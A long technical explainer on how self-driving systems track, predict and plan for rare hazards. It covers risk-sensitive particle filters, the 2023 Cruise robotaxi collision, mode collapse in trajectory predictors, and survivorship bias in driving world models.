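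However, in each frame the tracker reports only the objects it has just matched to a detection, so that its predictions for unseen objects do not count as false positives. A pedestrian who walks behind a van stays in the tracker's memory but disappears from the list that a planner would receive. For safety, the tracker should also report remembered objects, with growing uncertainty about their positions and a falling probability that they are still present. Without that falling probability, a car would keep braking for people who had left the street minutes earlier.

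### Class labels and objects without a name

A perception system can pass on a probability for each class instead of a single label, so that prediction can account for every class, as in the Tempe example with invented numbers.

Class probabilities also let evidence build up. Suppose a system starts with a 5 percent belief that an object is a pedestrian, and each of the next three frames fits a pedestrian twice as well as it fits the alternatives. The belief rises to about 10, 17 and then 30 percent. A system that outputs only its top label might give no sign of a pedestrian in any of these frames. The example is optimistic, though, because successive frames tend to share the same errors and should count for less than independent evidence. A detector's score of 0.3 can be read as a 30 percent probability only if engineers have checked the scores against real outcomes and corrected them. Forecasting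 every object under four classes also takes up to four times as much computing as forecasting it under one.

An occupancy grid can represent objects that fit none of the perception system's classes. It divides the surroundings into small cells and stores the probability that each cell contains something solid. If a cell starts at 1 percent and each lidar return is ten times likelier when the cell is occupied, the probability rises to 9 percent after one return, 50 percent after two and 91 percent after three. The car can then avoid a mattress or a person lying down without recognising either. Occupancy alone does not show where an object is going, so some systems also estimate a velocity for each cell, which helps once the object has started to move. Before then, the planner needs an assumption about what the unidentified object might do.

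### Multiple-hypothesis tracking

When objects pass close to one another, it may be unclear which detection belongs to which object. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several complete explanations and uses later data to choose among them. The number of explanations grows quickly. With two tracked objects and two new detections, each detection could come from either object, from a new object or from a false alarm. The two detections cannot come from the same tracked object, which leaves 14 combinations. After three such scans there are more than 2,700.

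Trackers therefore prune explanations. Besides applying a simple probability cut-off, they can use N-scan pruning, which takes the explanation that is most likely now and deletes every other one that disagrees with it about the scan N steps ago. This assumes that later data have resolved any ambiguity about that scan, as *Multi-Scan Implementation of the Trajectory Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filter* (2019) notes. At ten scans a second and with N set to 3, the tracker has 0.3 seconds to determine which of two people emerging from behind a bus is heading for the road. If the wrong explanation is the most likely one at that point, the tracker deletes the right one.

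*Adaptive mixture approximation for target tracking in clutter* (2022) calls pruning "destructive" and favors merging similar hypotheses into one broader hypothesis that keeps their combined probability. Merging works well when the hypotheses are similar. But if the tracker merges "walking towards the road" with "walking towards the shop", the average is a person standing still between the two, which makes the hazard much harder to detect.

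*Hybrid Poisson and multi-Bernoulli filters* (Williams, 2012) proposes another method, called recycling. The tracker stores the probability that each tracked object exists. When this probability becomes very low, the tracker stops following the object individually and adds its probability to a background map, which gives the expected number of untracked objects in each area. In simulations, this gave similar accuracy with a fraction of the tracks. Recycling also works for the driver, passenger and child near the parked van, because it adds up their small probabilities instead of deleting each one.

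The same map covers objects that no sensor has detected yet. After each scan that finds nothing, the tracker multiplies the expected number of undetected objects in an area by the chance that the sensor would have missed them. In one of Williams's simulations, this number falls from 50 to about 0.17 within roughly 30 scans. Where the sensor cannot see, such as behind a van, the chance of a miss is 100 percent, so the number does not fall.

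*Multiobject Tracking for Thresholded Cell Measurements* (2024) states that recycling "does not discard any information". This claim is too strong, because the map no longer records which earlier sightings belonged together. *Association-Based Track-Before-Detect with Object Contribution Probabilities* (2025) uses the same technique and more accurately calls it an approximation. Recycling also treats a plastic bag and a child the same way if they have the same probability of existing, so it gives a tracker with limited computing time no basis for allocating more of it to the child.

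### How a particle filter works and why it loses rare faults

Particle filters are a good place to add such a reason, because they represent a belief as a limited number of samples and someone has to decide where those samples go. Each sample, or particle, is one complete guess about the state of the world, such as "the rover is here, moving at this speed, with wheel 3 locked". The share of particles that make a particular guess stands for its probability. Dearden, Willeke and colleagues (2004), in *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers*, a report on a NASA project, describe the procedure:

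1. Draw a set of particles from the initial belief.
2. Move each particle forward in time at random, following a model of how the system behaves. Most particles in a normal state remain normal, and a few may jump to a fault.
3. Weight each particle by how likely the latest sensor readings would be if its guess were true.
4. Draw a new set of the same size, choosing each particle with a probability proportional to its weight. Good guesses multiply and bad ones tend to die out.
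5. Repeat from step 2 with the next reading.

A particle filter works with almost any model, and engineers can adjust the number of particles to suit the available computing power, but it can miss rare states. If a filter has 1,000 particles and assigns a fault a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that no particle represents the fault is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 percent. The filter then gives the fault zero probability. Even sensor readings that fit the fault perfectly can't change this at that step, because they only change the weights of existing particles.

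Using more particles helps, but a rover's computer can handle very few in real time. Engineers could instead sample the fault 100 times more often when drawing the initial particles. About 10 of the 1,000 particles would then represent the fault, and the chance that none did would fall to about 1 in 20,000.

### The risk-sensitive particle filter

*Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* (Thrun, Langford and Verma, 2001) turned this idea into a general method, using the Space Shuttle to show why it is needed. Engine failures are extremely unlikely, even when some evidence points to one, so an ordinary particle filter would probably not represent them. But the filter should track them despite their low probability, because missing one could cause the mission to fail.

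Their filter spreads its particles according to probability and risk together. If r(x) is the risk of state x, then

share of particles at x ∝ r(x) × P(x | data).

This requires two changes to the standard procedure. The filter draws the initial particles in proportion to risk times probability, and it replaces the weight in step 3 with

weight = [r(new state) / r(previous state)] × P(sensor reading | new state).

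The filter divides by the risk of a particle's previous state because the previous set of particles already reflects that risk. Without the division, the filter would count the same risk again at every step. If a fault has a risk of 100 and normal operation a risk of 1, the filter multiplies a particle's weight by 100 when it jumps from normal to fault, makes no further adjustment for risk while it stays in the fault, and divides its weight by 100 when it returns to normal.

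The risk function measures how much harm it does to lose track of a state. Thrun and colleagues calculate the expected future cost from each state twice. In one calculation the system knows its state and chooses the cheapest action. In the other it has lost track, and its action is a mixture of a random choice and the worst possible one. Both calculations allow for a small chance that the system later loses track or recovers. The risk is the difference:

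r(x) = V(x, lost) − V(x, tracked),

where V is the expected future cost. A state gets a high risk only if knowing about it would change the outcome, which is close to the test for which hazards a system can drop.

The parked van is a simple example if we ignore everything after the car has passed. If someone steps out, the best action is to crawl, which has a cost of 60. The worst action costs 10,000 and a random one costs 3,521 on average, so an equal mixture of the two costs about 6,760. Subtracting the 60 gives a risk of about 6,700. If nobody steps out, the same calculation gives a risk of about 40. Someone steps out only once in 1,000 passes, but multiplying each probability by its risk gives that possibility about 14 percent of the particles. A filter with 100 particles would therefore have about 14 for the pedestrian, while an ordinary filter of that size would usually have none.

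Thrun and colleagues tested the method on Pearl, a robot that assisted residents of a care facility in Pennsylvania. Parts of the crowded dining room were off limits because the robot could hurt someone there, and its sensors detected obstacles only at a height of 34 centimetres. Using sensor data from the facility at dinner time, the researchers "kidnapped" the robot by moving it to an unknown place in the data, and the filter then had to determine its location. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

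| Average result | Standard filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings needed to recover at location A | 120 | 89.3 |
| Sensor readings needed to recover at location B | 301 | 203 |
| Sensor readings needed to recover at location C | 63.2 | 53.2 |
| Safety violations after a kidnapping | 96.1 | 57.4 |

Violations fell by 40 percent with almost the same amount of computation. All three locations were in high-risk areas, where the new filter puts more of its particles, so faster recovery there is expected. The table does not show whether recovery became slower elsewhere, which would be the expected tradeoff. The planner in the violations test used only the most likely position. Since the filter overweights dangerous positions, violations may have fallen partly because the robot more often acted as if it were somewhere dangerous.

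The other experiment used Hyperion, a rover built at Carnegie Mellon University. At the 17th time step, one wheel jammed against a rock, and it came free when the rover reversed. At the 30th step, the gear on another wheel broke permanently. The two faults produced very similar sensor readings. With 1,000 particles or more, the risk-sensitive filter had almost no error, while the standard filter still made errors with 100,000. Dearden and colleagues, who report the same experiment, describe the standard filter's remaining problem at 100,000 particles as a slight delay in detecting the faults. With fewer particles, its estimate never left the normal state. They also found that the risk-sensitive filter identified the correct faults with as few as 100 particles.

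These results are less conclusive than they look. The rover data came from a simulation, and the researchers tuned the loss function by hand instead of calculating it with their own method. The sequence also had only about 40 steps and two faults, so it provides little evidence of how often the filter would report a fault during weeks of healthy driving.

### Limits of risk weighting and later work

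After risk weighting, the share of particles in a state no longer equals its probability. To recover the probability estimate, the software has to divide each particle's weight by its risk. For example, if 10 of 1,000 particles represent a fault with a risk of 100, their share is 1 percent, but the corrected estimate is 1 in 10,000. A planner that skips this correction will be far too cautious. In the van example, it would slow down for a pedestrian whose probability is 1 in 10,000, although slowing is worthwhile only above 1 in 4,750.

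Weighting also cannot restore a state that the filter never drew. The modified weight applies only after a particle has entered the fault state, and particles still move according to the ordinary model. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 probability of starting at each step, there is a 90 percent chance at each step that none of 1,000 normal particles will jump to it. When one does, its extra weight gives it about 90 copies in the next set, before the sensor readings are taken into account. The filter therefore has about the right number of fault particles on average, but they arrive in clumps separated by long gaps. A fault that starts during a gap goes unnoticed until another particle jumps to the fault state. Drawing the particles themselves from an altered distribution solves this problem, and planners use the same approach.

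Dearden and colleagues describe a filter that looks ahead instead. Before moving each particle, it calculates how well the new sensor reading fits every state the rover could enter next, including every fault. It can therefore find a fault however rare it is, if the evidence is strong enough. For example, if a fault has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 but makes the reading a million times more likely than normal operation does, 99 percent of the particles will move to the fault. Each particle takes much longer to process, but the researchers found that the filter was still more accurate for the same computing time on simulated data. On real data from K-9, a NASA rover, it detected rocks under the wheels earlier than a standard filter. Looking ahead does not help when a fault has no immediate effect on the sensors, and the researchers thought risk weighting might still be useful then.

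The same project developed a filter that groups similar faults. A jam in any of the three wheels on a rover's right side looks much the same, so the filter starts with one possibility, "fault on the right side", and splits it into separate faults for each wheel once enough particles support it. Similarly, a single entry can represent everyone who might step out from behind a van. In simulation, the grouping filter gave better estimates than a standard filter when there were few particles.

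Dearden and colleagues had only just begun testing on real rover problems, because the rovers had too few sensors and there was little data on actual faults. Verma's doctoral thesis, *Tractable Particle Filters for Robot Fault Diagnosis* (2005), continued the work and reports a significant improvement over the classical filter, again on a simulated six-wheeled rover. *A Novel RSPF Approach to Prediction of High-Risk, Low-Probability Failure Events* applies risk sensitivity to predicting when a part will fail, using real vibration data from a fatigue fault in a critical aircraft component. It builds the rare, high-risk event into the equation that moves the particles forward. This addresses the problem of states that are never drawn more directly, though the method was tested on only one component.

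### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The Cruise robotaxi collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when a system acts on a single explanation. A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis gives the following times relative to the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian.

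| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| About −2 | The robotaxi's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

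The robotaxi braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, after it had stopped classifying the pedestrian reliably. This supports marking space as occupied even when the system cannot classify the object, but it also shows how late such a response can be. Exponent's summary suggests that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, but by its own stopping-distance calculation, braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. A system that kept the pedestrian in its belief state after losing sight of her, with a wide range of possible positions, would have had about two seconds to slow down. Koopman similarly argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car should not have "forgotten" someone whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away.

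The car moved again because of a different mistake. The software determined where an impact had occurred from the object's tracked position just before contact. The lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over instead of staying put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not identify this as a place to stop.

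Exponent found that the missing label did not contribute to this, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable road user when it chose its response. The fault lay in accepting one location for the impact despite evidence for another. The car had just braked for something directly ahead, and its anti-lock brakes had activated as the front wheel ran over her. Suppose that staying put and blocking the lane causes 5 units of harm, and that driving on with a person under the car causes 5,000 units of extra harm. Staying put is then better whenever the chance of a person underneath is above about 1 in 1,000. It could therefore have been the better choice even if the software had given a side impact a fairly high probability.

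Blocking the road was a concern for Cruise, whose stranded cars had already drawn heavy criticism in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design, and recommends that after a collision, a car locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it, before moving.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, so driving was unlikely to reveal the problem in advance. According to the company, the updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

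## Keeping unlikely movements in motion prediction

Uber's software predicted movements from hand-written goals, and it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Most current predictors learn from recorded traffic instead. For each road user, they output a small set of possible paths, often six, and give each path a probability. The usual ways of training and scoring these models favour common movements, so the set can easily leave out a rare one.

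### Training on one recorded future

A recording shows only one of the possible futures. If a driver went straight but might have turned, the data contain only the straight path. A model trained to predict a single path with the smallest squared error learns the average of the possible futures, which may be a path that nobody would drive. A model that outputs several paths, all fitted to the data together, often produces nearly identical ones. This is one form of mode collapse, in which a model outputs only the most common futures and leaves out others that are possible.

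Most engineers therefore use winner-takes-all training, which repeats these steps for each recorded example:

1. The model outputs a fixed number of paths, each with a probability.
2. The training software measures how far each path is from the one the road user actually took.
3. It moves only the closest path towards the recorded one and leaves the others where they are.
4. It raises the probability of the closest path and lowers the rest.

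Different outputs then specialise in different movements. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to K-means clustering, a standard method that divides data into a fixed number of groups and represents each group by its average. Each output settles at the average of the recorded paths it was closest to. The groups stay distinct, but most of them end up where most of the data is, so the model splits "go straight" into many slightly different paths.

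*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes mode collapse to winner-takes-all training, while Wu and colleagues credit the same method with preventing it. They disagree mostly because they use different baselines. Winner-takes-all training gives more variety than fitting every path at once, but it still assigns several outputs to one manoeuvre. A rare turn gets its own output only if it occurs often enough, or is far enough from the other paths, to draw an output away from ordinary traffic.

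Sharp turns are very rare in Argoverse 2, a driving dataset. *MoCAR* (2026) analyses 681,968 short segments from it, and only 860, about 1 in 800, turn by 45 degrees or more within 1.5 seconds. Each of the model's six predicted paths was the closest to the actual path about equally often. All six outputs are therefore in use, but they may not include turns, since six slightly different straight paths could produce the same even split.

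### How minimum-error metrics treat a rare turn

Engineers usually score a predictor by its minimum error, the distance between the recorded path and the closest predicted one. They average this distance over the whole path or measure it only at the end. They also report a miss rate, the share of cases in which even the best prediction ends more than a set distance from the recorded endpoint. *Recover to Predict* (2026) sets this distance at 2 metres.

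Minimum-error scores count only the closest predicted path, for good reason. *FlowATC* (2026), which predicts aircraft movements, notes that planes with the same recent track may turn left, turn right, continue or enter a holding pattern. A score based on a single path would penalise a model for covering several of these, even if one of its paths was almost exactly right. But a minimum-error score also favours models that use their limited outputs for the most common movements.

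Suppose a car goes straight in 99 percent of cases, at one of two equally common speeds, and the two paths end 10 metres apart. In the other 1 percent, it turns across the road and ends 30 metres from either straight path. The model is allowed to output two paths.

| Paths the model outputs | Error if the car goes straight | Error if the car turns | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight speeds | 0 m | 30 m | 0.30 m |
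| The average speed and the turn | 5 m | 0 m | 4.95 m |

Leaving out the turn gives a much better score. If the turn has probability *q*, the mean error is 30*q* for predictions that omit it and 5(1 − *q*) for predictions that include it. These are equal when *q* is 1/7, so omitting the turn scores better at any lower probability. In the parked-van example, slowing down was worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 4,750.

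Other scores have different thresholds. With squared distances, which are closer to what K-means minimises, covering the turn improves the score if the turn's probability is above 1 in 37. With a 2-metre miss rate, the probability must be above 1 in 3. None of these thresholds depends on harm, so a turn into an empty side street counts the same as a turn into the ego vehicle's lane.

A third path would reduce the error in this example to zero, but real traffic has more than two speeds, so the same competition arises with six paths. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes how allowing many more paths makes the minimum error deceptively low, because with enough guesses one will land near the recorded path.

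### Probability cut-offs

Many predictors start with 64 paths and then reduce them to five or six. Zhou and colleagues say that many industrial systems pass no more than three to the planner. When they trained their own model to output three paths instead of six, its miss rate on Waymo's driving data rose from 12 to 20 percent.

The simplest way to reduce the number of predicted paths is to keep the most probable ones. Suppose 60 of the 64 paths equally split the 99 percent probability of going straight, and the other four equally split the 1 percent probability of turning. Each straight path has a probability of 1.65 percent, and each turning path 0.25 percent. The five most probable paths are therefore all straight, and they account for only about 8 percent of the total probability.

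Wu and colleagues compared this cut with two alternatives. Suppression keeps the most probable path, drops any others that end within 1.2 metres of it, and repeats the process with the remaining paths. Merging sorts paths into groups by where they end and replaces each group with its weighted average. The results below are for Wayformer, one of three predictors they tested, on the nuScenes and Waymo datasets.

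| How the model gets to five paths | nuScenes: final error | nuScenes: misses | Waymo: final error | Waymo: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most probable | 8.3 m | 71% | 11.0 m | 70% |
| Suppression | 7.0 m | 64% | 10.8 m | 68% |
| Merging | 3.1 m | 63% | 5.0 m | 76% |
| Train it to output only five | 3.0 m | 58% | 3.7 m | 62% |

Merging reduces the error by more than half, but it produces the most misses on Waymo, probably because an averaged path can fall between two real ones. The same can happen when a tracker merges hypotheses. For a rare turn, merging is still safer in principle than keeping only the most probable paths, because it can combine the four turning paths into one that keeps their total probability of 1 percent.

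Wu and colleagues also retrained the part of the model that assigns probabilities, to spread the credit for each recorded example across neighbouring paths. When they kept the five most probable paths, Wayformer's final error fell by 31 percent on nuScenes but only 6 percent on Waymo, where the miss rate rose from 70 to 76 percent. Even with better probabilities, the cut-off would remove the turn, because a model that correctly gives it a 1 percent probability will rank it near the bottom.

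Wu and colleagues warn that giving the planner many unlikely paths without a reliable ranking can make a car brake abruptly in normal traffic. The planner needs both the unlikely paths and believable probabilities for them.

Cut-offs are more harmful when several road users are involved. If each of five drivers has an independent 10 percent chance of doing something unusual, the chance that at least one of them does is 41 percent. A scene built from each driver's most probable path omits all of these unusual movements. *BEVTraj* (2025) notes that combining paths in order of confidence reduces the variety of the resulting scenes and can put two vehicles on conflicting paths.

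### Truncated sampling in token-based models

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes models that generate motion the way language models generate text. Each model has a vocabulary of short movements, called tokens. At each step it gives every token a probability, based on the map and all the movements so far, then picks one and continues. Each complete sequence is one possible future. Engineers use these models mainly to simulate traffic, and some also use them for prediction.

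Three common settings control the choice, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains them for language models:

- Top-k sampling considers only the *k* most probable tokens.
- Top-p sampling starts with the most probable token and adds others until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95 percent. It ignores the rest.
- Temperature changes the probabilities themselves. If one token has 99 percent and another has 1 percent, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the rarer one to about 1 in 9,800, while a temperature of 1.5 raises it to about 4.5 percent.

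Top-k and top-p sampling delete possibilities, which is worse than failing to draw them by chance. Suppose a model chooses a token every half-second for 8 seconds, and a sudden swerve has a probability of 0.1 percent at each step. Without truncation, at least one of 32 sampled futures will contain a swerve about 40 percent of the time. If the swerve ranks 33rd and the model samples only from the 32 most likely tokens, no future will contain a swerve, however many are sampled.

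Engineers truncate the predicted distribution because its tail also contains many unrealistic movements. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which won Waymo's traffic-simulation challenge that year, chose among a few of the most probable trajectories, such as the top three. Always taking the most probable one gave little variety, but errors from random choices accumulated until vehicles drifted or moved unrealistically, so the model chose randomly only at intervals. *Trajeglish* (2023) sampled at a temperature of 1.5 without truncation, which improved its score in the challenge. The paper suggests this was because the challenge penalised missing futures much more heavily than inaccurate probabilities. A planner that relied on those probabilities would overestimate the likelihood of many rare events.

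*Learning Rollout from Sampling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several values of *k* on Waymo data. Realism scores, where higher is better, were 0.755 with the top 5 tokens, 0.765 with 32 and 0.763 with 64. A larger *k* only added noise in easy scenes, but it helped the model find plausible movements in hard scenes that it would otherwise have missed. The paper's own method therefore raises *k* when the model is uncertain, and it scored 0.767. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many tokens have similar probabilities.

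The gain is small, and entropy is a poor indicator of rare hazards. Entropy is low when the model assigns almost all the probability to the usual movement, as with a car that goes straight 99 percent of the time. The method therefore samples most narrowly when a hazard is possible but very unlikely. The formula limits this effect, because *k* cannot fall below 48 with the settings Wang and colleagues chose.

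Sampling also can't produce a movement that is missing from the vocabulary. *TrajTok* (2025) generates candidate movements from rules and then uses data to remove invalid ones, so the vocabulary covers more than the recorded movements.

### Measuring mode collapse

Minimum-error metrics compare predictions with what happened, so they can't show whether a model also covered what might have happened. Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025), in *Mode Collapse Happens*, developed a test that does, for situations in which two vehicles are about to cross or merge:

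1. Find pairs of vehicles that start on different paths and later use the same stretch of road, entering it within 6 seconds of each other.
2. Define the interaction mode as which vehicle goes first. The direction in which the two vehicles rotate around each other reveals this.
3. At each time step, simulate both orders. The vehicles keep their recorded paths, but one accelerates while the other brakes, within limits for comfortable driving (1.47 m/s² along the road). An order is feasible if the vehicles do not collide.
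4. Count mode collapse whenever a feasible order appears in none of the model's predictions. Stop once only one order is still feasible.

In nuScenes, 351 of 16,756 vehicle pairs met the conditions, and 41 of these were in the validation set. Hugenholtz and colleagues tested AgentFormer, a 2021 predictor that outputs five futures for the whole scene. They compared it with a model in which every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction, and with an "oracle" that was given the vehicles' future paths but not their speeds and was also limited to five futures.

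| Model | True order in the most likely prediction | True order in any prediction | Time steps with a feasible order omitted | Final error of the best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74.0% | 89.3% | 69.8% | 6.48 m |
| Constant velocity | 80.6% | 80.6% | 100% | 9.04 m |
| Oracle | 86.0% | 100% | 18.6% | 8.41 m |

The oracle's 18.6 percent is a rough guide to how much omission comes from the limit of five futures, which is too few to cover the eight combinations that three interacting pairs can produce. AgentFormer's rate is far higher, so the limit explains only part of it. In the last column, which covers all validation scenes, AgentFormer ranks above the oracle even though the oracle never missed the true order. This is partly because Hugenholtz and colleagues designed the oracle to cover crossing vehicles, not to minimise distances.

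A feasible order may still be very improbable. If one car is already braking and the other is speeding up, a planner loses little by ignoring the reverse order. Hugenholtz and colleagues accept this and say most of the omissions do not seem problematic. Their measure doesn't account for how probable the missing order is or how much harm it could cause. A model could get a perfect score by always predicting both orders, but if it gave them equal probability, a car relying on its predictions would yield at every junction.

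Some of the omitted orders happened, which weakens the objection. AgentFormer failed to cover the true order in 10.7 percent of time steps and omitted a feasible order in 69.8 percent, so the omitted order was the one that followed in roughly 15 percent of the steps with an omission. That is too often for a planner to ignore when a collision is possible. In two of the 41 pairs, AgentFormer still had not covered the true order at the last moment when both orders were feasible. However, these are very few pairs, and consecutive time steps in one encounter are not independent evidence.

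The test also leaves out many dangerous movements. The simulated vehicles stay within the comfort limits, so an order that requires very hard braking or acceleration counts as infeasible. The simulation does not include drivers who leave the recorded path.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Collapse still occurs in newer designs. *PRISM* (2026) describes a model that plans the ego vehicle's path by sampling from a learned distribution. The model planned more accurately than its predecessor, but its samples were nearly identical, which the accuracy figures alone did not show. *MeanFuser* (2026) reports that plain diffusion models, which generate a path by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, often collapse too. To counter this, it draws the starting noise from several distributions, each tied to a different driving pattern.

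Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Futures Are Enough?*, propose a way to measure this kind of redundancy in planned paths. A separate model predicts what would follow from each path, and the software gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The effective number of futures is

*K*eff = (number of paths)² / (sum of all squared similarities, counting each path with itself).

The effective number of paths ranges from 1, when all six are identical, to 6, when all are completely different. Five identical straight paths and one turn give 36/26, or about 1.4. Liu and colleagues train their planner to match the effective number of a reference set of paths. Their planner scored 93.9 on a standard benchmark, against 93.8 for the best competitor in their comparison. The measure does not depend on which futures are present, so six paths with very different speeds could score close to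 6 even if none of them turns.

In Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge, models predict how several road users will move together. Zhou and colleagues' winning model missed the recorded outcome in 38 percent of cases, and in 49 percent for cyclists. These figures cannot be compared directly with AgentFormer's omission rate, because they count only futures that happened, but they show that six predicted joint futures often fail to include even the true one.

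### What the remedies cost

**Goals and anchors.** A predictor can start from a list of goals or typical movements, called anchors, and produce a path for each. If the list includes a left turn, the predictor produces a path for it, however rare left turns are. *JAM* (2025) shows examples with sharp left turns, which were rare in its data. A model that didn't assign movement types to its outputs failed to predict these turns, while versions that did assign them did better. This result is encouraging but rests on a few illustrated cases.

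Keeping unlikely movements in a prediction usually reduces its accuracy. *IMR* (2026) says that anchor-based methods reduce mode collapse but lose precision, and reports that a weighted training loss can avoid this tradeoff. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds its anchors by clustering recorded motion, which makes them easier to interpret, but a movement that occurs once in 10,000 recordings may never form a cluster. Designers who anticipate such a movement can add it by hand.

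Anchors also make calibration more important. If a planner treats six anchored paths as equally likely, it assigns almost 17 percent to a turn whose true probability is 1 percent. With the figures from the parked-van example, crawling is the best choice above 11.6 percent, so the car would crawl.

Zhou and colleagues use sequential decoding, which generates the paths in order so that each new path depends on the earlier ones and can cover a different movement. They also change training to reward the earliest path that comes close enough to the recorded future, rather than the closest path, and to treat all the others as wrong. This discourages later paths from repeating the same movement.

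With the same decoder, the new rule reduced the miss rate on Waymo data from 15.0 to 14.6 percent but increased the final error by about 4 centimetres. The first version took 143 milliseconds to produce six paths, compared with 69 for a standard predictor. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in the extra 74 milliseconds. A later version that produces the paths in parallel takes about 48 milliseconds.

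The confidence scores are harder to use. Zhou and colleagues do not require them to add up to 1, and argue that their ranking is sufficient for planning. The ranking is enough to choose the most likely path, but a planner that weighs harm against the drawbacks of slowing down also needs the probability of the lowest-ranked path, which could be 1 percent or 1 in 10,000.

Engineers can add a **diversity loss**, a training term that penalises predicted paths for being too similar. *Recall to Predict* (2026) combines a diversity loss with winner-takes-all training and a library of recorded movements. The model may reduce this loss by predicting paths that are different but impossible.

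In *MMCM*, Tokoro, Taketsugu and Ukita (2025) measured this problem in models that predict how a person's whole body will move. They divided recorded motion into clusters and treated a cluster as valid if someone with a similar starting pose had moved that way. They then measured how many valid clusters each model covered and how many of its 50 predictions fell inside them.

| Model | Spread of predictions | Valid clusters covered | Predictions that were valid |
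|---|---|---|---|
| DivSamp | 15.6 | 49% | 46% |
| DLow | 11.2 | 57% | 54% |
| CoMusion | 7.6 | 53% | 67% |

DivSamp's predictions were twice as spread out as CoMusion's, but they covered fewer valid clusters and included far more invalid motion. In one of DLow's predictions, the distance from a person's shoulder to their hand grew from 0.55 to 0.94 metres. A car that acted on such predictions would brake for physically impossible movements.

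**Metrics that penalise losing rare modes.** Tokoro and colleagues combine coverage and validity into a single score, so a model can't score well by spreading its predictions at random. When they removed predictions belonging to rare clusters, this score fell sharply, while minimum-error scores hardly changed. The score counts every valid cluster equally, however rare, which protects unusual movements but gives a harmless change of posture the same weight as a step into the road. It also treats a movement as invalid if nobody has recorded it after a similar pose.

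A model trained to do well on this score would probably lose some accuracy on common movements, because it can make only a fixed number of predictions. For driving, it might be better to distinguish futures by whether they require different responses from the ego vehicle. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier system, LookOut, that does this. In the two-speed example, if the car would respond the same way to both straight speeds, one predicted path could cover both, leaving the other for the turn. Engineers can also bias a predictor towards dangerous futures, or use video and scene generators to create examples that the recordings lack.

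## Training world models to predict accidents

Recordings of ordinary driving contain a few rare turns but almost no crashes. This causes a particular problem for world models, which are learned models that generate what would happen next if the ego vehicle took a given action. A planner can use one to compare actions before taking any of them:

1. Propose several paths for the ego vehicle, such as one that keeps its speed and one that brakes.
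2. Give the world model the current camera image and one of these paths, and generate a short video of what follows. Do the same for every other path.
3. Score each video for safety, progress and comfort.
4. Follow the path with the highest score.

The method fails if the world model predicts a harmless video for a dangerous path. Keeping speed will then usually score higher than braking, because it makes more progress and looks equally safe. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports this fault in two published world models, Vista and GEM, and describes training a third that mostly avoids it.

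### Why driving logs contain so few crashes

World models trained on driving logs can suffer from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that came through some danger. Test drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they become collisions, so even the dangerous moments in a log nearly always end safely. If a log contains 1,000 cases in which someone steps out close to the car, and the driver brakes in time in every one, a model can fit the recordings perfectly while giving a collision almost no probability. Another 1,000 such recordings would only strengthen the error. Giving more weight to rare events in the dataset can't correct it if no crashes were recorded.

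### The test on 100 accident scenes

The Wisconsin researchers took 100 videos from MM-AU, a collection of real dashcam footage of accidents, choosing ones in which the car carrying the camera was involved in the collision. Each model received one frame and the path the car went on to take, but no information about how anyone else would move. It then generated 25 frames, covering about four seconds. The researchers did this from four starting points, between 2 seconds and half a second before impact. They judged by eye whether each generated video contained a collision, with the models' names hidden and the videos in random order. They did the same for routine clips without collisions.

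| Generated videos that contain a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident scenes, 0.5 seconds before impact (100) | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Routine clips from MM-AU (50) | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Routine clips from nuScenes (100) | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The "neutral world model" is the researchers' own. Half a second before impact, the outcome is usually clear, so the difficulty of long-range prediction cannot explain the low figures for Vista and GEM. The gap is also far too large to be chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the neutral model's figure is about 78 to 92 percent.

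Vista and GEM avoided the collisions in four ways:

- The ego vehicle left its specified path, for example by stopping early. This was the most common way for both models.
- The gap stopped closing, because the other vehicle matched the ego vehicle's speed or the whole scene froze.
- The other road user swerved or changed speed.
- The other road user faded out of the picture.

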